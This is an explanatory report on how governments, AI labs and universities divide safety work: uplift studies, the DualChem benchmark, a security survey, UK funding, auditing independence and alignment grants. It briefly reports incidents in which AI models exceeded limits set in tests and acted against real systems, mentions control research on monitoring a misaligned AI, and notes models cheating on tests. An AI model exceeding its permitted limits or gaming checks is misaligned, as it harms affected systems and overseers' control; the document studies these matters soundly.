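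3. *Build a test for each skill.* This can be a harmless task that needs the same skill, such as writing a persuasive letter for a charity.
4. *Test the models*, before their release if the company allows it.
5. *Report the results.* Developers find out which safeguards to strengthen, and ministers find out which defences to pay for.

The British AI Security Institute (2026) also writes directly to the prime minister, whose office published one such letter on 30 November.

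Breaking an attack into skills helps show what is holding attackers back. Suppose a fraud has four steps, and an unskilled fraudster has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the whole fraud succeeds about 6% of the time. An AI system that raises the chance of success to 90% at one step raises the overall chance to only 11%, while one that does so at all four steps raises it to 66%.

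If the fraud also requires a fifth step, collecting cash in person, at which the fraudster succeeds one time in ten and AI is no help, the overall success rate drops from 66% to under 7%, still about ten times the rate without AI. Researchers who had never seen a real fraud might leave out this step and greatly overestimate the danger. Police who have watched frauds fail would be less likely to make that mistake.

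The weakness of this method is that somebody has to describe the threat first. Police files won't include attacks that only became possible with AI, or harm that an AI system causes without a human attacker.

### How an uplift study works

A model can pass every skill test without making anyone more dangerous, because an attacker could get the same help from a search engine. Uplift studies address this by comparing people who have AI with people who don't.

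Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give everyone the same task and amount of time. One group can use an AI model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be similar.

Suppose 50 people try to repair an old radio with AI and another 50 try without it. If 30 succeed with AI and 20 without, the uplift is 60% − 40%, or 20 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39 points, so the AI probably helped, but it could have helped a little or a lot.

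Studies of very hard tasks need many more people. If AI doubles the success rate from 2% to 4%, researchers need more than 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is a problem for misuse research because governments worry about tasks that nearly everyone fails, where a small increase in success could be very harmful.

METR has run uplift studies on ordinary programming. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in METR's first study. METR began a second study with newer tools in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the study would tend to underestimate the benefit.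 METR also had trouble measuring how long tasks took when developers had several AI agents working at once.

Misuse studies may have similar problems. Making the comparison group work without AI is increasingly artificial, and law-abiding volunteers may give up sooner than a determined criminal would. The choice of comparison group and participants can change the result, so evaluators would benefit from shared guidance. NIST published CAISSI's draft guidance on 24 November 2026, and it is open to comments until 22 February 2027.

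### A chemistry test

Benchmarks are quicker to run than uplift studies because they don't need volunteers. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a dual-use chemistry benchmark and the first from its partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts compiled 600 questions and Scale tested about 30 leading models on them. The models generally got about 50% right, and the best got about 67%.

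With 600 independent questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the best models' lead. More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit was low, but found no such pattern.

Answering a dual-use question isn't always a mistake, since a chemistry student may ask the same thing as a criminal. Older benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which are easier to judge. DualChem's ambiguous questions are closer to the requests that safeguards have to handle in practice.

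Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the researchers wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. DualChem can answer only part of that question, because a correct reply adds little if the novice could have found it in a textbook, and the novice may not be able to use it. FedScoop defines uplift as help beyond what a person already knows. By that definition, a model could give someone a lot of uplift even if it adds nothing to what they could already do with the tools they had.

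The partnership shows that a government can hand over the building of a test and still choose what it covers. Scale had experience building tests, and officials knew more about the risks. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government should also make the policy decisions. Scale keeps the test data private. It hopes to build more tests like this one, so it has a commercial interest in governments wanting them.

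### What national security practitioners fear

The people who advise governments on security also tend to put misuse first. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of the respondents, 87% were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included former senior officials, diplomats and retired generals, and some academics and technical experts.

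Respondents each picked the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security. Most (72%) chose adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and "humans gradually ceding agency" to AI tied for third with 39%.

The closest of these four answers to loss of control was ceding agency, which suggests a slow handover of decisions more than an AI system breaking free. But when the researchers asked about control directly, the median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Many respondents therefore put misuse first while also thinking loss of control was quite likely.

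The question may have favoured misuse. It was about threats to national security, which many of these people have spent their careers defending against foreign adversaries. The "adversarial misuse" option also covered several dangers. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which can make people more likely to choose those near the top.

The priorities changed when specialists considered nuclear weapons. When asked for their top three risks from AI in nuclear systems, 62% included wrong or ambiguous advice from AI, 62% included people trusting AI too readily under time pressure, and 52% included the difficulty of understanding how the AI reached its output. They mainly feared an accident, which interpretability research could help to prevent.

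The sample was not representative. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited only in the United States, through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and 111 of the 350 people they invited completed the survey. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to take part, which may have raised the estimates for loss of control.

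The survey also closed six days before the first of a series of disclosures about AI models that had gone beyond the limits set for them in tests and acted against real computer systems. OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July and UK AISI on 4 August. The survey's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) that the incidents would have influenced the results. Misuse might still have come first, but we can't tell from the survey.

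### Britain's funding plan

Budgets give a different view of a government's priorities. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced AI measures worth around £600 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The government gave no total, but EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the main items and got £621 million.

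| Purpose | Amount | Share of £621 million |
|---|---|---|
| Biological defence | £165 million | 27% |
| Cyber defence | £130 million | 21% |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 19% |
| Other AI measures, such as investment in companies, chip design and economic research | £206 million | 33% |

The biosecurity funding includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for tracking dangerous diseases and developing treatments. The cybersecurity funding includes £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in important computer systems, and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's cyber defences.

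HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) has no separate budget line for alignment. It lists testing, research and technical standards as the purposes of the AI Security Institute's £120 million, so any new money for alignment would probably come from that sum. Even if the institute spent all of it on alignment, biological and cyber defence together would receive almost two and a half times as much. If it divided the money equally among the eleven programmes in its 2025 agenda, alignment and control together would get about £22 million, and biological and cyber defence would get more than thirteen times as much.

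These ratios exaggerate the difference in research priorities. Much of the defence money will pay for work such as disease surveillance and vaccine development, which costs far more than employing mathematicians to study debate. Cyber defences don't make a model less likely to attack, but they can also protect against a misaligned AI system, because a hospital's computers need the same protection whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. The Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the plan in the context of the summer's incidents, in which the intruders were AI models.

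### What the state adds to the labs' work

Labs also study misuse heavily, mostly under their safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million in computing power, model credits, access to models and technical support to Britain's new laboratory, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The better explanation for why a government should do this research itself is therefore that it has information and powers that labs lack, not that it is interested in misuse.

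Governments also have secret intelligence. A lab can see what people ask its own models, but usually not what they ask a competitor's model, whom they meet or what they buy. Security agencies may know some of this and can tell researchers which threats are realistic. But secrecy also means that outsiders often can't check the government's choices. For example, 64% of the chemical and biological weapons specialists in the American survey were very or extremely concerned about AI worsening dual-use problems in biology, compared with 41% for chemistry, yet the US government chose chemistry for its first benchmark with Scale. It may have had good reasons, such as unpublished work on biology.

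Governments also have legal authority. If a lab catches a fraudster, it can close the account, but the fraudster can open another with a different company. Police can investigate and arrest the fraudster, and a legislature can require every company to meet the same safety standard. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that 93% of the 42 specialists who answered the survey's cybersecurity questions supported mandatory rules to reduce cyber risks from AI.

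Finally, a government can build defences outside the model, such as vaccines, which work regardless of which model an attacker used, if any. The AI Biosecurity Lab will work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Its partners will include Britain's agencies for public health, animal health and defence science.

Such defences are especially important against models with public weights, whose safeguards users can remove. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If a company releases a closed model that is unusually good at hacking, its safeguards may therefore give a hospital only about half a year to fix its computers before criminals can download a similar model.

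## Comparative advantage as an explanation of the division

Even if a lab is better than a government institute at every kind of research, it can make sense for them to divide the work. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why countries trade. It also applies to researchers with limited time.

Suppose a lab can produce either 10 units of interpretability research or 5 units of misuse testing in a year, while a government institute can produce either 1 unit of interpretability research or 4 of testing. The lab is better at both. But for each unit of testing, the lab gives up 2 units of interpretability research, while the institute gives up only a quarter of a unit. The institute therefore has a comparative advantage in testing.

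| Arrangement | Interpretability | Misuse testing |
|---|---|---|
| Each splits its time evenly | 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 | 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 |
| The institute only tests, and the lab fills the gap | 9 + 0 = 9 | 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 |
| The institute only does interpretability, and the lab does all the testing | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4.5 + 0 = 4.5 |

If the institute only tests, the lab can produce the remaining half unit of testing in a tenth of its year. Together they do as much testing as before and produce 3.5 more units of interpretability. If the institute only did interpretability instead, keeping testing at the same level would leave a total of only 2 units of interpretability.

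This gain depends on what the lab does with the time it saves. If it moves the freed researchers to product work, total interpretability falls from 5.5 units to 5. No market prices push each body towards the work it does best either, so somebody has to decide, as UK AISI does when it looks for solutions that suit a government-backed organisation.

### What each group has

In practice nobody has output figures this neat, so arguments about comparative advantage in AI safety usually start from what each group has.

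Labs have the weights of the most capable models, the computing power for large experiments, and the pipelines that train new models. These resources suit them to research on training methods, which requires training frontier models in different ways and observing the results. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says labs are uniquely positioned to do such work, but that in many kinds of useful inquiry they "do not retain a comparative advantage". OpenAI thinks the field needs outsiders to do conceptual and theoretical research, especially in case today's main methods stop working.

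The labs' advantage in interpretability may be smaller than it looks. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) points out that interpretability researchers need a model's weights but may not need the latest model. Evaluators can do some of their work through an API, the connection customers' software uses to send requests to a model. But Ho and colleagues worry that safety researchers who leave the labs will understand less about the systems they are trying to make safe.

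Governments have classified knowledge, some independence from the companies, and the power to bring competitors together. Classified knowledge matters for fewer tests than one might expect. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) compares two tests for biological risk. The first checks whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon. Its designers may need secret information and deep access to the model, so a government institute should build it. The second measures how much a model helps people by providing unclassified information. Its designers need biologists but probably no secrets, so governments can pay outsiders to build it.

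Governments' power to convene is easier to see. The Alignment Project, UK AISI's grant fund, has backing from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as Canadian and Australian public bodies and several philanthropies. Government status also helps institutes get access to models and gives them leverage over reluctant companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation*.

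Academics have theoretical skills, long horizons and the freedom to publish. *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) presents an economic model of which research suits universities and which suits companies. Universities can be indispensable at an early stage because they let scientists follow their own interests, while companies are better suited to later stages because they can direct scientists towards work with a higher payoff.

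Suppose an idea needs five steps to become a useful product, each step has a 50% chance of success, and the product would be worth £10 million. Before the first step, the idea has a 1 in 32 chance of success, so its expected value is about £310,000. Before the last step, its expected value is £5 million. A company that can move its scientists between projects will therefore tend to put them on last steps. But if nobody works on first steps, companies will eventually run out of ideas that are ready for the last one.

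| Group | Asset | Research it suits | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | Weights, computing power and training pipelines | Training methods, and failures that appear only in new models | Much interpretability research can use older or open models |
| Governments | Classified knowledge | Tests for advanced weapons and attacks by hostile states | Many misuse tests need no secrets |
| Governments | Independence | Checks on companies' safety claims | Companies often control access |
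| Governments | Power to convene | Shared standards and joint research funds | Companies can refuse to take part |
| Academics | Theory and long horizons | Proofs and early-stage ideas | Careers often reward shorter projects |
| Academics | Freedom to publish | Criticism and repetition of labs' experiments | Labs can withhold models and data |

### Why an outsider's test is a different product

The numerical example treats a unit of testing as worth the same whoever produces it. But if a lab reports that its own model is safe, its customers can't be sure it would have reported a bad result.

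Suppose 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 18 of them. If the testers report every result, 82 models pass and 2 of those are dangerous, or about 2%. If developers hide half of the bad results, 91 models pass and 11 of those are dangerous, or about 12%, so a pass is much weaker evidence that a model is safe even though the test is equally good.

When the lab and the institute split their time evenly, only 2 of the 4.5 units of testing are independent. When the institute specialises, 4 of the 4.5 are, so the amount of testing that outsiders can trust doubles while the total stays the same.

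Independence can even reverse the division of work implied by comparative advantage. Suppose the institute can produce only 0.4 units of testing a year. It must now give up 2.5 units of interpretability for each unit of testing, compared with 2 for the lab, so under the simple theory the institute should do interpretability and leave testing to the lab. But the lab can't produce an independent test of its own model, however much effort it spends. If the public needs independent tests, the institute is more useful for testing than the lab, even though it works more slowly.

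*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which a company has the access to test its model properly but lacks credibility, while outsiders may be credible but often lack access. Labs can test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but a competitor has its own interests.

An experiment in another industry provides good evidence that independence affects results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements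 without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit. The changes reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest people. The factories also cut their emissions. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, and AI companies may behave differently from Indian factories.

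The Gujarat auditors were private firms both before and after the changes to who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. A government might therefore get independent tests of AI by assigning and paying private testers instead of doing the testing itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes such a system for the United States, with fees from companies that opt in.

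Government ownership doesn't guarantee independence either. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral technical oversight by independent federal agencies. The American centre is part of the Commerce Department, so it was never one of those agencies. An institute that tests models by agreement with their developers also depends on those developers for access, even if its staff are free to reach their own conclusions.

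### Two proposals for dividing the work

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for lessons in nine auditing systems from high-risk industries. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves when the information was sensitive, checks were expensive, the risks were uncertain, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. For aircraft, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the checks, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body oversees them.

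On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that examine a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private firms could check a company's management and security and run tests that need only ordinary access.

Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors the deep access too. They argue that most governments struggle to keep enough experts and to adapt as models change. They also don't want one institution to have too much power over AI. Governments would set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones.

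The disagreement is partly about whether expertise or independence is harder to obtain. Private auditors can probably hire specialists faster than governments can, but there are only a few frontier labs, so each auditor would depend on a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues themselves blame such dependence for accounting failures such as Enron and want auditors to explore other ways of getting paid. Until someone other than the labs chooses and pays the auditors, the case for governments running the most sensitive tests seems stronger.

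### Checking the predictions

If comparative advantage explains the division, each group should concentrate on work that uses its own assets and mostly avoid work that depends on another group's.

Government testing fits this prediction well. UK AISI works on cyberattacks and crime with agencies that know about both, and its results come from outside the companies. Some evidence also suggests that its tests add to the labs' own. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers then addressed before releasing the models.

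The labs' work on training methods also fits this explanation, but their interpretability research fits it less clearly. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers in the first version of the 2024 count. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had weights, computing power and training pipelines, so those assets can't explain the difference. Anthropic's own interests and staff are a better explanation.

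Control research seems at first to fit the theory badly. The AI Security Institute built ControlArena, which imitates the labs' code and infrastructure, to study whether monitoring would stop a misaligned AI system inside a frontier lab. The labs have the real systems, yet the 2024 count included no control papers from them. The theory could still hold if outsiders are more willing to look for ways a lab's precautions could fail. ControlArena is also open source, so academics can use it without a lab's permission.

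UK AISI's use of complexity theory to study alignment is harder to explain by comparative advantage. The work requires mathematicians more than computing power, so labs lose much of their usual advantage. But this favours universities at least as much as governments, and universities already employ most complexity theorists.

The institute's main contribution may be to match those people with problems. *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* sets out its plan to do this. Its alignment team thought that there were already enough problems for ten times as many theorists, and that people could work on most of them separately. The grant fund had raised £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

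On this view, the institute is using its ability to bring researchers together, and it needs some in-house theorists to choose good problems and judge proposals. This explanation works if their research mainly supports the grants, but less well if they spend most of their time on proofs that a university could have produced.

### Calling any division efficient

Comparative advantage doesn't explain a government institute's research choices if we can pick the advantage afterwards to fit whatever the institute did. We can attribute its testing of models to its independence, and its work on mathematics to the fact that mathematics is cheap or helps it award grants. If it had avoided mathematics, someone could have said that universities do it better.

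The same problem affects lessons from other industries. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their case studies describe existing arrangements without directly measuring how well they work. They assume instead that a system will be effective if the auditor's strengths suit the industry's needs. But a division of labour can last for years because of history or politics, and can look efficient until something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

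Comparative advantages can also result from earlier decisions. *Examples of governments doing good in house or contracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Sandia National Laboratories, which works on the safety of American nuclear weapons and employs a great many electrical engineers. The US government acquired that expertise by paying for it. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly argue that public and private bodies can both learn to build AI evaluations if they have enough money.

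Suppose the institute in the example hires interpretability researchers and can eventually produce 10 units of interpretability a year, or still only 4 units of testing. It would then give up 2.5 units of interpretability for each unit of testing, while the lab would give up 2. Leaving independence aside, the institute should then specialise in interpretability. It previously had an advantage in testing partly because nobody had funded it to develop other skills.

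A stronger test would measure each group's abilities before deciding who ought to do what. A lab, an institute and a university could each attempt the same set of problems, with outside judges comparing the quality and cost of the results. It would also help to see whether a group's priorities change when its resources do. Suppose a lab gave an institute the weights of its newest model and the computing power to study them. If comparative advantage explains the division, the institute should then do more interpretability research. If its priorities stayed the same, a shortage of specialists or instructions from ministers would be a more likely explanation.

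## The public-goods case for governments funding research that labs neglect

Comparative advantage can show who should do a piece of research, but not whether anyone will pay for it. A company pays for research when it expects to get back more than it spends, but much of the benefit of safety research goes to people who will never be its customers, and some of the rest goes to its rivals.

### Why a lab would turn down a good project

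Suppose a project to make AI systems more honest costs £10 million. The results would be worth £4 million to each of five labs and £40 million to everyone else. The total benefit is £60 million, six times the cost. But a lab that paid for the project alone would spend £10 million to gain £4 million, so no lab pays.

Published research is a public good. One lab's use of it leaves no less for the others, and whoever publishes it can't easily stop anyone from using it. A lab could keep its results secret, but it would still lose £6 million unless the resulting lead over its rivals was worth more than that. The public would also lose most of the benefit.

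The five labs could also share the cost, so that each paid £2 million and gained £4 million. But if one lab refuses and the other four pay £2.5 million each, the lab that refused still gains £4 million without paying. Every lab therefore has a reason to wait for the others.

Labs sometimes overcome this problem by pooling money. Leading AI developers and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 and have put more than $10 million into it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Its grantees include teams that test AI agents for cybersecurity risks and a University of Toronto project on how AI agents in a group punish bad behaviour. But pooling only works if the labs' combined benefit is greater than the cost. If the honesty project were worth £1 million to each lab, the five labs together would gain only £5 million, so they would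 turn it down even though the total benefit was £45 million.

Training on human feedback is different because it improves the product. If it costs a lab £10 million and brings in £15 million of extra sales, the lab will pay for it, however much the public also gains. A government that paid instead would mostly be saving the lab £10 million.

Public money therefore adds most where research costs more than its private benefit but less than its social benefit. The figures in this table are invented, and every project costs £10 million.

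| Project | Benefit to the lab that does it | Total benefit to society | What happens without public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | £15 million | £55 million | The lab pays |
| Honesty research that every lab can use | £4 million | £60 million | Nobody pays, and society loses |
| A safety test that nobody needs | £1 million | £3 million | Nobody pays, and nobody should |
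| Making a chatbot flatter its users | £15 million | £5 million | The lab pays, and society loses |

Real funders can't see these figures, so they have to guess from what labs neglect. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and DARPA gave a similar reason for AI Forge. Neglect alone is weak evidence, because labs also neglect ideas that don't work.

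Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, left Google DeepMind thinking that most of the safety research worth doing belonged inside labs. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving calls that "a bad take". Irving thinks lab researchers come to see the work they are best placed to do as the only work that matters, and that groupthink narrows their choices further. If so, labs will neglect some research even when it would benefit them.

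### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The founding partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, included:

- *public and research bodies:* the Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA;
- *companies:* Anthropic and Amazon Web Services;
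- *philanthropies and investors:* Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

The fund offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon Web Services added up to £5 million of cloud computing credits, and private investors could back researchers who wanted to start companies. Irving called alignment "under-resourced", which is close to the public-goods argument. Ministers also had an economic motive, because they thought distrust was one of the biggest obstacles to AI adoption.

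The fund covers control as well as alignment. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorted its topics by academic discipline, and ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* listed information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, cognitive science, and benchmark design among them.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and in February 2026 announced 60 winners, about one application in thirteen. New backers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute, had by then raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. UK AISI described three of the projects:

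- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and what it should forget.
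- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Its results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make training easier to predict and steer.

Labs would not normally hire economists and physicists to improve their next model, so at least some of these grants seem to fit the rule.

In February, UK AISI planned to open a second round of the fund that summer. It later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. Between February and late October, UK AISI announced neither a second round nor any results from the first on its blog. There is no evidence yet that the grants have worked, though eight months is too short to judge research in mathematics.

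Several of the people behind the fund have also left. In June 2026, Irving and other members of the alignment team founded a non-profit called Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the theory of how neural networks learn.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million programme is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for the programme, says ARIA chooses programmes partly on the grounds that nobody else is likely to achieve the same result. This criterion is close to the public-goods rule.

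The original aim, in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. In outline, the method has four steps:

1. Engineers build a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are unsure about.
2. They write down what counts as safe, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout.
3. An AI system proposes a way to run the grid and a certificate, which is a proof that the proposal stays within the limit.
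4. A small program that people trust checks the certificate, and nothing runs unless it passes.

Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, so people don't have to trust the AI system that found it. They still have to trust the model of the grid. If the engineers forgot that one storm can bring down two power lines, there may be a blackout even though the proof is valid.

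ARIA hoped that a working example would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind such a "gatekeeper". In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million strand, almost a third of the budget, that would have paid a non-profit to develop the machine-learning skills the method needs. It moved the money to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. In 2026 it switched its demonstrations from areas such as energy and supply chains to cybersecurity. Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme had also assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview says rapid progress has proved that wrong.

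The new focus has a good precedent. About a decade ago, a DARPA programme built software with proofs of its key properties, and the software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Proofs for larger systems took too much human effort, and ARIA hopes AI can now do that work.

As of early December 2026, ARIA invites teams on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA has closed several of the programme's theory projects, including one on the learning theory of AI safety, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. Its focus has shifted from limiting powerful AI towards protecting everything else from it. This work may well be useful, but it is closer to what governments already wanted to fund.

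### Whether public money replaces private money

Government funding can lead companies to cut their own, an effect economists call *crowding out*. If a government spends £10 million on alignment research and companies respond by spending £4 million less, the field gains only £6 million, and the other £4 million has in effect gone to the companies.

ARIA's £18 million strand shows how a funder can avoid paying for work that labs would do anyway. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the team came to expect many of the skills it was about to fund to arrive soon "by default". Labs were already developing them for their own reasons, so ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed.

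Another safeguard is to ask applicants whether their research would happen without the grant. UK AISI's Challenge Fund, which gives grants of up to £200,000, is for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants* page. But anyone who wants a grant has a reason to claim this. Following the 41 shortlisted teams that the Alignment Project turned down would be more informative. The more of those teams that did the research anyway with someone else's money, the less the project's 60 grants probably added.

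Private money has become easier to find since the fund began. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, agreed within six weeks of first talking to the new non-profit to give it $108 million, plus $52 million if it meets conditions on hiring and computing needs. The full amount is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Resolution expects more philanthropic money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

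This weakens the case for another public fund that does the same thing, since alignment theory is no longer as short of money as it was in July 2025. But Resolution says the field is short of experienced researchers, and it doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need a lot of training. Employers underfund training because a trained researcher can leave for a rival. Governments may now add more by funding doctoral students and junior researchers in universities than by competing with philanthropists for the same senior people.

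### Research that also speeds up AI

Some safety research also makes AI more capable. The Stanford project will test whether a change to the model's design can speed up training, which any lab would want. Dalrymple said ARIA's proof tools could be "invaluable" to frontier labs because the labs need hard new tasks to train their models on.

Suppose the project in the honesty example also brought dangerous AI closer, at a cost to the public of £55 million. The total benefit would fall from £60 million to £5 million, half the project's cost, so the government shouldn't fund it. Labs would probably value a faster way to train models at more than £4 million, so one might pay for the project anyway. Research with a large effect on capabilities therefore tends to fail the public-goods rule on two counts, because it does less good and needs less government funding.

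Dalrymple replies that the two effects can support each other. Cheating is much harder for a model that has to prove its code correct in every case than for one that only has to pass some tests. Labs that train on such proofs may get models that are both more capable and easier to check. This is plausible for software, where people can say precisely what "correct" means, but less convincing for a faster optimiser, which would work equally well for a careless lab.

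In practice, nobody knows how large either effect will be when a proposal arrives. UK AISI listed five criteria for its first review: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. It could easily add the effect on capabilities. Resolution plans to review its results for dangerous uses before publishing them openly, and public funders could require the same.

### Company money and company people

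OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of its funding. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said the project "complements our internal alignment work" and that the field needed independent teams. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported that the gift came "amid questions over digital sovereignty".

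It is fair for labs to contribute. In the honesty example, they receive £20 million of the £60 million benefit, so they could reasonably pay a third of the cost. But they might gain influence in return. Even if a company never vetoed anything, officials who hoped for another £5.6 million might avoid a project likely to embarrass the donor, such as one that looks for failures in OpenAI's monitoring.

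The 60 grants show no obvious sign of this, since many are in fields that labs have mostly ignored. But we can't tell from the grants whether any awkward proposals were rejected. Outside experts and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, which gives some protection. The Alignment Project also has connections outside companies. Bengio, whose non-profit won a grant, is on the advisory board that guides the project's direction.

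ARIA's founding chair, Matt Clifford, took a job at Anthropic and resigned from ARIA on 7 September 2026 after an MP raised a possible conflict of interest, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that MPs wanted to know how the arrangement had been approved. As chair, he would have overseen public money for research that might show his employer's models to be unsafe.

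Funders could reduce these risks by publishing what each backer gave, keeping company donors out of decisions on individual grants, and making advisers step aside when their own organisations apply. Refusing company money would be simpler, but taxpayers would then pay for benefits that go partly to the labs.

### Whether governments choose well, and which body should choose

ARIA misjudged how fast AI would improve and how willing the world would be to adopt gatekeepers. Officials are not obviously better than companies at predicting how research will turn out, and when they are wrong they lose public money, whereas a company loses its own.

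One reply is that a public funder can back many different ideas and stop the ones that look unpromising. If each of the Alignment Project's 60 projects independently had a 2% chance of a major result, there would be a 70% chance that at least one would succeed. Resolution's founders think safety research at labs has "collapsed into too few total bets". They have an interest in saying so, since they are raising money for an alternative, but it matches Irving's experience. Public funding could have the same problem if one small team picks all the topics. If the team shares a mistaken assumption about what matters, 60 projects may be little more likely to produce a major result than one.

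In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argued in November that UK AISI shouldn't become a research funder, because it must not overstretch its technical staff, its most critical asset. They want it to concentrate on what it alone can add. For example, it could set a research agenda for a few "big bets" with ARIA, help decide the priorities and lend its technical teams. One topic they suggest is how to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

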